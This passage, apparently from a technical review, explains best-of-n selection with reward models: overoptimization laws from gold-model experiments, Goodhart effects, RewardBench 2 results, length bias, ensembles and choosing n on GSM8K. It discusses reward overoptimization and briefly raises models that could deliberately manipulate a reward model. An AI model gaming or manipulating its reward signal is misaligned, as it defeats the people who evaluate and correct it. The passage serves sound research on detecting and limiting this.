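A judge from a different model family is a better choice, but it can still be inaccurate. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) uses such a judge and takes the majority of three verdicts, varying the positions of the responses. On 20 pairs from a dataset about truthfulness, the judge agreed with the correct label 60% of the time. The paper calls that clearly above chance, but random guessing would get at least 12 out of 20 right about a quarter of the time.

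Researchers should also tune n, just as they tune the learning rate of a trained method. They should do this on separate prompts, because choosing n on the test prompts would favor the baseline. An n that is too small or too large weakens the baseline and makes a new method look better. AlpacaFarm is unclear about which n it used. Its main table gives a human win rate of 50.7% for best-of-1024, another table gives 51% for best-of-16, and an appendix puts the best n at around 16. These may be two similar results or one result with two labels. Tuning also matters in theory. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that best-of-n with a properly tuned n is optimal for win rate under mild conditions.

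Because best-of-n needs no training, it is easy to overlook how long the sampling takes. In AlpacaFarm, drawing 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts took about four hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. At that speed, producing the best-of-1024 answers for the 805 test instructions would take about ten hours, while training the PPO model to its peak took less than two.

Methods with the same maximum number of samples can also use different amounts of compute. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) compares methods that can stop sampling early, all with a limit of 24. ConSol used between 5 and 12 samples on average, depending on the benchmark, while CITE used between 21 and 24. Reporting these averages beside the accuracy shows readers how many samples each gain required. Another solution is to fix the total number of samples, as Raman, Asi and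 Kale (2025) did in *AdaBoN* when they compared an uneven division of samples among prompts with ordinary best-of-n. Scoring can require a lot of compute too. With 128 candidates, ordinary best-of-n needs 128 scores, while Best-of-Nash needs 8,128 pairwise comparisons.

The most common imbalance is between a trained model that answers once and a selection method that gets many attempts. In a comparison by Hosseini and colleagues, a fine-tuned model won 41.5% of the time, while Best-of-Nash, choosing from 64 samples of the untrained model, won 50.5%. The fine-tuned model might also have improved with 64 attempts and a selector. Faria and Smith gave all methods the same compute per question by sampling many answers from the DPO model and taking a majority vote.

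Their comparison leaves out the compute used for DPO training, about 1.75 × 10^19 arithmetic operations. An 8-billion-parameter model like theirs needs roughly 16 billion operations to generate a token, so the same compute could generate about 1.1 billion tokens, or 2.2 million answers of 500 tokens each. Best-of-16 generates 15 more answers per prompt than a DPO model that answers once, so its extra compute would match DPO's training compute after about 146,000 prompts. That is far more prompts than most experiments need, but few for a popular product.

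## The gold reward model experiments on overoptimization

In AlpacaFarm's simulation, large values of n lowered the win rate when enough of the training labels were wrong. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured where this kind of decline begins. They used a reward model in place of human judges, which let them measure quality with up to 60,000 candidates per prompt.

### A reward model in place of people

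The experiments involve two kinds of reward model. The gold reward model has 6 billion parameters and comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. Its score counts as the true quality of a response. The proxy reward models are smaller, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and do the selecting. An experiment has four steps:

1. A GPT-3 model, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, writes pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions.
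2. The gold model scores both responses, and the higher-scoring one counts as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which Gao and colleagues held back 10% for validation.
3. Each proxy trains on the remaining comparisons. It learns which response won, but not the gold scores.
4. Best-of-n selects by proxy score, and the gold model scores the winner.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the design with openly available models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They explain that the gold model should be much larger than the proxies so that the proxies cannot fully capture it, just as human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

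Gao and colleagues published the answers that best-of-n sampling selected for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 1.2-billion-parameter model generated the candidates, and a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model scored them.

| n | Winning answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
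| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score can only rise as n grows. The gold score fluctuates for a single question, but its average over many questions smoothly rises and then falls.

### The best-of-n law

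The curve has a simple formula. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the selected responses and the reference model, and let R be the average gold score, set to zero for a single sample. Gao and colleagues found that

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are positive numbers fitted to each proxy. The square root is a natural choice because, for small changes to a model, KL divergence grows with the square of the change.

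When d is small, the gain is close to αd. The loss, βd², grows faster and eventually overtakes it. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at

d = α/(2β),

where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence, the whole gain has disappeared.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 147 candidates.

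| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is very flat near its peak when plotted against n. Best-of-16 achieves 90% of the possible gain, and using 1,000 candidates instead of 147, the peak, loses only 5% of it. In this example, a team that overshoots the peak mostly wastes compute. Performance drops seriously only when n is enormous, with best-of-60,000 about as good as best-of-4.

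A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many curves, so Gao and colleagues also tested whether theirs could predict new data. They chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The extrapolated curve predicted the new gold scores well. The proxy scores grow roughly in proportion to d, but not closely enough for a straight line to predict them.

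Few teams would have enough compute to repeat that test. Coste and colleagues stopped at 12,500 candidates for each of 1,000 prompts, and generating and scoring those took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs.

### What moves the peak

With the language model and the training data held fixed, larger proxies had a smaller β, and both coefficients changed smoothly with the number of parameters. Researchers can therefore estimate the best gold score for a proxy of a given size without running the whole experiment.

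Small changes in β have large effects on the best n. If β in the example fell from 0.25 to 0.125, the peak gain would double from 1 to 2, but the peak would move from 4 nats to 16, and reaching it would take about 24 million candidates instead of 147. A team with a proxy that good would run out of compute long before reaching the peak.

More preference data also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, although the coefficients changed less regularly than they did with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as a single pass, but a single pass over 8,000 comparisons gave a much better one.

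Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxy reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to selection, whether they reached that loss through model size or data. Their results support this only weakly.

The experiments compared candidates from language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from selection because its responses were better to begin with. Model size had little effect on overoptimization. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, which suggests that the larger model did not find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence for a general rule.

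### Reinforcement learning and the KL scale

Gao and colleagues ran the same experiments with reinforcement learning, using PPO, and needed a different formula:

R = d(α − β log d).

The logarithm grows more slowly than d, so the gold score falls more gradually after its peak. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives the team tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient. Larger proxies again had a smaller β, and a single α worked for every proxy size.

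Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in gold score, both while the score rises and while it falls. Coste and colleagues plotted PPO runs out to 150 nats, while their largest n corresponds to 8.4 nats, although they calculated KL differently for the two methods.

One reason is that best-of-n's KL divergence grows only with log n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Training can also change a model in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds to the KL divergence without changing either score. Best-of-n causes little of this unrelated change. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, for a simplified model of text generation, that best-of-n performs nearly as well as the best possible method at the same KL divergence.

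KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimized. In WebGPT, for example, the reinforcement-learning model's greater KL divergence does not alone show that reinforcement learning optimized harder against the reward model.

The proxy score is a better basis for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but it later reached a higher peak gold score.

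In these experiments, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning affected the gold score like stopping the training early. The penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

### Selection on noise

Some of the gap between proxy and gold scores would appear even if the proxy had no systematic weakness. If each proxy score were the gold score plus random noise, the top-scoring response in a large pool would usually be a good one with positive noise, so its proxy score would overstate its quality. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

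The size of the effect is easy to calculate if the gold scores and the noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and gold scores. A response whose proxy score is z standard deviations above average then has an expected gold score ρz standard deviations above average. The winner's proxy score is, on average, as far above the mean as the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. If m stands for that expected maximum, then

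expected gold gain = ρ × m.

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a page on the website gwern.net, lists the values of m.

| n | Expected maximum m | Gold gain if ρ = 0.5 | Gold gain if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.41 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 1.87 |

These figures are in standard deviations. With ρ = 0.5, the noise has three times the variance of the gold scores, and only a quarter of the winner's apparent improvement is real. The gain still grows with every added candidate as long as ρ is above zero.

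The values of m also explain the first part of the best-of-n law. Dividing m by d gives 1.29 at n = 4, 1.30 at n = 16 and 1.32 at n = 64, so under normal noise the gold gain is almost linear in d, as in the law with β = 0. This noise lowers α and flattens the curve but cannot produce a peak, so the fall that Gao and colleagues measured must come from another kind of error.

### Errors that can make quality fall

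Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training comparisons. The proxy learns to reward length, and selecting for length works until the answers are longer than anyone wants. Gao and colleagues expect this kind of error to account for most of β. If so, a smaller β means a more robust proxy. This is an interpretation, since the experiments did not vary the kind of error.

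Another possible cause is that very large errors are too common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors that are independent of quality but sometimes huge. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a response with an extremely high proxy score is probably very good, because an error large enough to explain the score by itself is almost impossible. If the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, the response is most likely ordinary and has a very large error. Stronger selection then finds larger errors instead of better responses, and average quality returns to its level before selection.

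Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. In the most realistic test, the Starling 7B reward model scored 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were close to a normal distribution. They therefore suspect that the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because the responses that the proxy overrated most also tended to be bad. They could not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

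A link between a proxy's errors and true quality can do more harm than heavy-tailed errors. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out what happens to best-of-n as n grows when true quality has a maximum and a minimum. If the errors are independent of quality and normally distributed, the quality of the selected response approaches the maximum. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, it plateaus, and with heavy-tailed errors it falls back to the average. But if the errors are normal and largest for bad responses, best-of-n can do worse than picking a response at random, because the bad responses get the most extreme scores. In one simulation where selection failed this way, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

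An average measure such as pairwise accuracy can miss this problem because best-of-n depends mostly on the top 1/n of the ranking. A proxy that goes wrong only in the top thousandth of responses looks fine at n = 30 but can fail at n = 1,000. For the same reason, a curve that rises throughout a pool doesn't show whether it would keep rising at larger values of n.

This limits what tests on real tasks can show. Gui and colleagues also examined published pools of answers to mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction-following prompts, where a program can check correctness. Falls were rare and occurred only in code generation. The pools held 32 answers per prompt, so this result is reassuring for small n but does not contradict the falls at much larger n in the gold-model experiments.

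### How the peak grows with preference data

Gao and colleagues showed that more comparisons help, but they did not find a formula for how much they help. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias studied the question again with newer and larger models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*.

Their gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The researchers split these into pairs, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, computed curves of gold score over a range of n, and recorded the highest point of each curve.

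The theory behind the study extends the calculation for normal noise. It treats the gold scores of all possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two limits then apply to the average gain. A method that stays within a KL budget of K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), whatever it knows about the responses. The data impose the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and any response outside the comparisons is average as far as the data can tell. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected maximum of the compared responses that suit the prompt, which grows no faster than the square root of log M. Together,

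gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues also proved that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same order, even with noisy labels.

The experiments agree with the predicted growth. For each type of proxy, the team fitted a constant plus a multiple of √log M to the peak gains of ten models trained on different amounts of data. The fit explained most of the variation with noiseless labels and best-of-n, with an R² of 0.992 for the 0.6B proxy, 0.989 for the 1.7B and 0.972 for the 4B. The noisy labels came from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed about a third of them. The table compares alternative formulas in three of the best-of-n settings.

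| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

These results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root, but they do not settle the choice between √log M and log M. With the 0.6B proxy and noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better. With noiseless labels, the difference between the fits was statistically significant for both larger proxies but not for the 0.6B proxy. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because they give almost the same curve between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

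Either way, the returns diminish quickly. Under the √log M formula, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to about 10,000 brings half the improvement of increasing it from 600 to 300,000.

Aouad and colleagues advise letting the KL budget grow in proportion to log M. A smaller budget leaves some of the possible gain unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. For best-of-n, KL divergence is close to log n − 1, so following this advice means increasing n as a power of M. The exponent is uncertain because the theory's upper limit on the gain involves log M, while the gain it guarantees involves log √M. A hundred times as much data might therefore justify anything from ten to a hundred times as many candidates. The published fits describe the height of the peak, not the n at which it occurs, so they do not test this advice directly.

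### What a gold model leaves untested

The gold model can be wrong, and these experiments cannot detect its errors. In the riddle about holes and water, the usual answer is a sponge, but the gold model scored it 0.48 and a pothole 0.55. By the gold score, best-of-30,000 improved on best-of-10, though most people would disagree.

Gao and colleagues built every reward model in their study from GPT-3, which makes shared errors a particular risk. They warn that their results may not carry over to human judges because of correlations between reward models. For example, if the gold model and the proxy both overrate confident but false answers, human ratings could peak at a smaller n than the gold model's scores do.

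A gold model that agrees with people on ordinary text may also become unreliable on optimized text. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories, and it picked the story with more votes 79% of the time. They then used it to evaluate models trained on smaller judges' verdicts. They point out that agreement with votes on human-written stories does not show that the gold judge is reliable on the trained models' stories. When they repeated part of the evaluation with a different judge, the results were inconclusive.

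Human labels are less consistent than those in the original study, where the response with the higher gold score was always labeled as preferred. Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of their labels to imitate human disagreement, and Aouad and colleagues added noise that was strongest for close pairs. Random reversals don't reproduce the systematic mistakes people make, such as choosing an answer because it looks well supported.

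The models of 2022 also could not deliberately manipulate a reward model. Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may break down for systems that can, so it is risky to apply coefficients from that period to current models.

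## RewardBench 2 and the choice of a reward model

Most teams that use best-of-n have no gold reward model to measure how good their selections are. They often start from a published reward model, and the easiest way to choose one is by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with known answers. This works only if reward models with higher scores also select better responses.

An early benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt and counts how often a reward model scores the better one higher. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse language models after RLHF. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, and tested whether its scores predict how well best-of-n sampling performs.

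### Four responses instead of two

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are unpublished questions that real users had typed into a chatbot.

| Domain | Prompts | What the right response does |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Meets a checkable constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the correct answer |
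| Safety | 450 | Refuses or complies as appropriate |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked, not a slightly different one |
| Ties | 102 | Gives one of several correct answers, such as a color of the rainbow |

Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones. The reward model passes only if it scores the right response highest, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%.

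Some of the wrong responses in the factuality domain contain ordinary mistakes, and others contain mistakes that a language model inserted on instruction. Two language models checked the labels, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. Reward models had more trouble with the ordinary mistakes than with the inserted ones. For precise instruction following, all four responses to a prompt come from the same language model, which keeps the quality of the writing similar, so the right response differs from the others mainly in meeting the prompt's constraint.

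*RMGAP* (2026), a later benchmark that also uses one right and three wrong responses, points out that a single ranking error is enough to fail an item. Pairwise accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how often the right response comes first. Suppose a reward model ranks 90% of the right-wrong pairs correctly. It passes 73% of the items (0.9³) if its errors are independent, 70% if no two errors fall on the same item, and 90% if every item it fails has all three pairs ranked wrongly.

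Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. The best model in the paper averaged 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions.

### Benchmark scores and best-of-16

For the selection experiment, Malik and colleagues drew 16 candidates per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model without preference training. The prompts came from seven existing tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models scored the candidates, and the team graded the one it scored highest for each prompt. Across the reward models, the average RewardBench 2 score correlated with the average best-of-16 result at 0.87.

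That is a strong relationship, but very bad reward models account for much of it. The paper lists separate results for 17 reward models, including three that the team deliberately trained on reversed preferences. Five of the 17 show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Base model of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 |
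| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, with reversed preferences | 42.0 | 49.8 |

The correlation across all 17 models is 0.92. It falls to 0.66 without the three deliberately damaged models, and it is close to zero among the ten that scored between 59 and 70. Correlations usually shrink when the range of scores narrows, but teams comparing good reward models usually face a narrow range. The benchmark is therefore much more useful for ruling out bad reward models than for choosing between similar ones.

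Malik and colleagues first tried stronger language models as generators, but so many of the 16 candidates were correct that selecting among them made little difference. The 0.87 therefore applies to a fairly weak generator on tasks where selection can make a large difference.

Benchmark rank is still a better guide for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. The top-ranked reward model, which is based on Llama, was the best of the 17 at best-of-n selection, but PPO training with it raised the Tulu model's score on a separate set of tests only from 54.1 to 54.5. Most of the Tulu-based reward models raised that score to about 60. For PPO, the reward model and the language model should come from the same family, while best-of-n worked well across families.

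Reward models also tend to give higher scores to responses from their own base model. This bias could distort a benchmark with responses from many models, which is one reason RewardBench 2 uses 20 of them. In best-of-n, all candidates come from one model, so the bias should mostly cancel out.

### Equal accuracy, unequal selection

Pairwise accuracy can mislead. Suppose a prompt has ten responses, with true quality from 1 to 10. Reward model A ranks them correctly except that it reverses the order of the worst four, while reward model B reverses only the best four. Each gets 6 of the 45 pairs wrong, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 87%.

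The table gives the average true quality of the winner over all groups of n responses from the pool.

| n | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 7.11 | 7.11 |
| 4 | 8.79 | 7.79 |
| 8 | 9.78 | 7.22 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 7.00 |

The two reward models are equally good at n = 2. As n grows, A's errors stop mattering because the worst responses are almost never selected. B's errors affect nearly every choice, and its results get worse after n = 4. A benchmark of random pairs would not distinguish the two models.

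The choice of training pairs affects how well a reward model can separate good responses from very good ones. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyzed a simplified case in which each pair contains the best of k samples and one independent sample. With unlimited data, the learned score of a response at percentile u is (k − 1)·log u, plus a constant. For k = 2, responses at the 95th and 99th percentiles are only 0.04 points apart, which gives the better one a 51% predicted chance of being preferred. For k = 16, the gap is 0.62 points and the chance is 65%. Larger gaps are easier to learn from a limited number of pairs, but a large k leaves few comparisons between middling responses.

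### Better selection with a lower benchmark score

In one image-captioning study, selection improved while benchmark accuracy fell. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained small scoring layers on top of frozen models that process both images and text. Each training pair was a caption from the web and an altered version of it, for example with a red fence changed to blue.

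One of these reward models then chose the best of 16 captions in four tests, which paired each of two image sets with each of two captioning models. Of the captioning models' default captions, 37% mentioned an object that was not in the picture, compared with 40% of the captions the reward model chose. Perfect selection would have reduced the rate to 8%, so good candidates were available.

Li and colleagues next retrained the reward model on the generating models' own outputs. An automatic checker labeled candidate captions and answers to visual questions as right or wrong, which produced 3,462 training pairs. With the retrained reward model, the share of selected captions with invented objects fell to 32%. The reward model's accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for image-and-text reward models, fell from 67.9% to 61.5%.

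This is probably because the two tasks involve different comparisons. Benchmark pairs contain other models' responses and errors chosen by annotators, while best-of-n requires separating one model's better attempts from its worse ones. In a further test, every scorer ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time, but this ability did not help them find the most truthful of 16 real captions. Malik and colleagues' finding that inserted factual errors are easier to detect than ordinary ones also supports this explanation.

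The same checker labeled the captions and measured the improvement from retraining, so the result shows fewer invented objects, not necessarily better captions overall. On question answering, the retrained reward model selected answers no better than an earlier one did.

A benchmark that suits best-of-n can also be a poor guide for another use. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used reward models to pick training data from a pool covering many prompts. The model that was most accurate within prompts picked a lower-rated set than a model trained to match each prompt's average rating.

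### Length and formatting

Selection also magnifies a reward model's biases. The best known is a preference for long responses, which can start in the training data. *RRM* (2024) reports that around 60% of the preferred responses in one training set were longer than the rejected ones. The reward model trained on this set chose longer responses at n = 8 and n = 64 than a version trained on corrected data.

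Even a moderate correlation between score and length has a large effect when there are many candidates. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 between the two in reward models that developers had trained to have no length bias. By the earlier formula for normally distributed scores, with a correlation of 0.47 and 64 candidates, the winner would be 0.47 × 2.34 = 1.1 standard deviations longer than average, or at about the 86th percentile for length. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that the same correlation holds among the candidates for a single prompt. AlpacaFarm measured the effect directly and found that best-of-16 selection doubled the average length.

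Formatting has a similar effect. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) used four reward models to select among responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. With all four, the share of selected responses containing bold text or lists rose as n grew.

A simple length penalty can do harm because some questions need long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two corrections for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response. Reward models also rely on several related features, so suppressing one can shift selection toward another.

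The direction of the length bias is also unpredictable. Li and colleagues used the same recipe to train reward models from two sizes of base model. The correlation between score and length was −0.57 for the smaller reward model and +0.44 for the larger one.

### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models make different errors, combining their scores should cancel some of them. Two studies from 2023 tested this idea with best-of-n.

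Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, which changed the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. They tried three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean with a penalty for disagreement,

score = mean − λ × variance.

For example, suppose the five models give one response scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 7, and all give another response a score of 2. The first response has the higher mean, 2.2 against 2. The lowest-score rule picks the second response. So does the penalty with λ = 0.5, because the variance of 5.76 reduces the first response's score to −0.68.

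At 12,500 candidates, the largest n tested, the ensembles improved the gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% when the training labels were clean and up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The lowest-score rule and the penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean still showed some with noisy labels. Overoptimization hurts a single reward model most at the largest n, so a team using a moderate n should expect smaller gains.

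Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and made their ensembles more varied by pretraining a language model five times from scratch with different seeds, then training five reward models from each version. The 25 largest reward models had similar pairwise accuracy on summaries, with an average of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them scored the same 64 summaries, their top choice matched only 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 26% if they did not.

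A larger reward model compared the best-of-64 summaries with unselected ones:

| Selector | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five reward models from one pretrained model, mean score | 87.3% |
| Five reward models from separate pretrained models, mean score | 90.0% |

The judge was trained on the same preference data as the selectors, which could have inflated these figures. A separate language model not trained on that data also preferred the ensembles' choices.

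Each reward model's scores for a prompt include an arbitrary constant. This constant doesn't affect which candidate has the highest mean score across models, but it can change which has the highest minimum or median. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

Ensembles cannot correct errors that their members share. When Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles for reinforcement learning, about 50% of dialogue answers were in list form, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The reward models mostly gave these changes higher scores, so a penalty for disagreement between them had little effect. Best-of-n usually moves less far from the reference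 model, but it uses the same scores and can favor the same features.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a similar failure in PPO training. Responses still grew almost to the maximum length with a penalty for disagreement among four reward models, but using the lowest score as the reward kept them shorter.

Pretraining several language models is too expensive for most teams, and every member of an ensemble has to score every candidate. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews approaches that need less computation, such as putting several scoring layers on one shared model or averaging the weights of separately trained reward models into one. However, these approaches may also cause the members to share more errors.

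### Testing on one's own samples

Li and colleagues advise anyone choosing a reward model to test how well it selects from their own model's samples. The candidates do not depend on the reward model, so a team needs only one pool of responses for each of a few hundred typical prompts and can score the same pools with every reward model under consideration. People, or a model that took no part in the selection, then judge the top-scoring responses at the n the team plans to use. Prompts on which two reward models choose the same response need no judging. With 400 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a small lead should not decide the choice.

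The same pools can show how much a perfect selector would gain. If nearly all the candidates are good, as with the stronger generators that Malik and colleagues tried, even an excellent reward model will make little difference. The pools also make it easy to check for length bias. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) ranked 50 responses per prompt by reward and calculated the average length at each rank. If length rises toward the top while the judge's ratings do not, the reward model is selecting for length.

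## Choosing n on grade-school mathematics

After testing reward models on its own samples to find which selects best, a team still has to decide how many candidates to draw. It can't choose this number by reward model score alone, because the highest score in a pool never falls as the pool grows. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and proposes a way to choose n from records that a team may already have.

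### Where accuracy peaked

A program can mark GSM8K answers by comparing them with the correct result. Three small open models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3.5-4B, each wrote 512 responses to every one of the 1,319 test problems. OASST-RM-2.1, an open reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, scored the responses. With every response marked, the researchers could calculate best-of-n accuracy for each n without drawing new samples.

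The average score of the selected response kept rising with n for all three models, but accuracy did not. With Qwen, accuracy was highest at n = 1 and fell by 1.5 percentage points, or about 20 problems, by n = 256. With Llama, it peaked somewhere between n = 2 and n = 128, at least 0.33 points above a single answer, and then fell by at least 0.84 points by n = 256. With Gemma, it peaked in the same range, at least 4.84 points above a single answer. It then fell by at least 0.61 points, but at n = 256 it was still 4.23 points above a single answer.

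With two candidates, the selector affects accuracy only when one is right and the other wrong. For Qwen, best-of-2 with OASST did not beat a single answer, so OASST must have been no better than chance at picking the right answer in those pairs.

Switching reward models changed the results far more than any choice of n. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, best-of-256 improved accuracy by 23.7 points for Gemma, 15.9 for Llama and 3.1 for Qwen. A team that sees accuracy fall at small n should therefore try another reward model before tuning n.

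### Estimating every n from one outcome per prompt

Few teams have 512 marked responses per prompt. More often, they have a log with one model response per prompt and its outcome, such as a user's rating. Schweisthal and colleagues use such a log to estimate how well best-of-n would have done. The team must be able to draw new samples from the model that produced the log, but nobody has to judge them.

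The method also uses a predictor, which estimates how likely a response is to succeed. In the GSM8K experiment, the predictor converted the reward model's score into a probability of being correct, based on 3,500 separate problems. The estimate for a given n then takes five steps:

1. For each logged prompt, draw a pool of new responses and score them, along with the logged response, with the reward model.
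2. Find the winner of every possible group of n responses and average the predictor's estimates for these winners. The rank weights from the WebGPT estimator do this without listing the groups.
3. Work out how much more often best-of-n would return the logged response than the reference model does. This weight is n times the share of groups of n − 1 new responses in which the logged response would beat every member. It estimates the multiplier n·u^(n−1).
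4. Correct the predicted value with the real outcome: value = average prediction for winners + weight × (outcome − prediction for the logged response).
5. Average this value over all logged prompts.

For example, say the log holds one response to a prompt, the team draws three more, and n = 2. From the lowest reward score to the highest, the predicted chances of success are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The average prediction for the higher-scoring response in each possible pair is 0.73. The logged response is the third of the four, so it beats two of the three new ones and its weight is 2 × 2/3 = 1.33. If it was wrong, the correction is 1.33 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.8, and the prompt contributes 0.73 − 0.8 = −0.07. If it was right, the prompt contributes 1.27. Neither number is a valid probability, but the average over thousands of prompts is a sound estimate.

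The correction makes the estimate right on average even when the predictor is poor. Over many prompts, the weighted gaps between outcomes and predictions average to the error in the predicted value, so adding their average removes that error. A better predictor still helps because it makes the gaps smaller, which makes the estimate less noisy.

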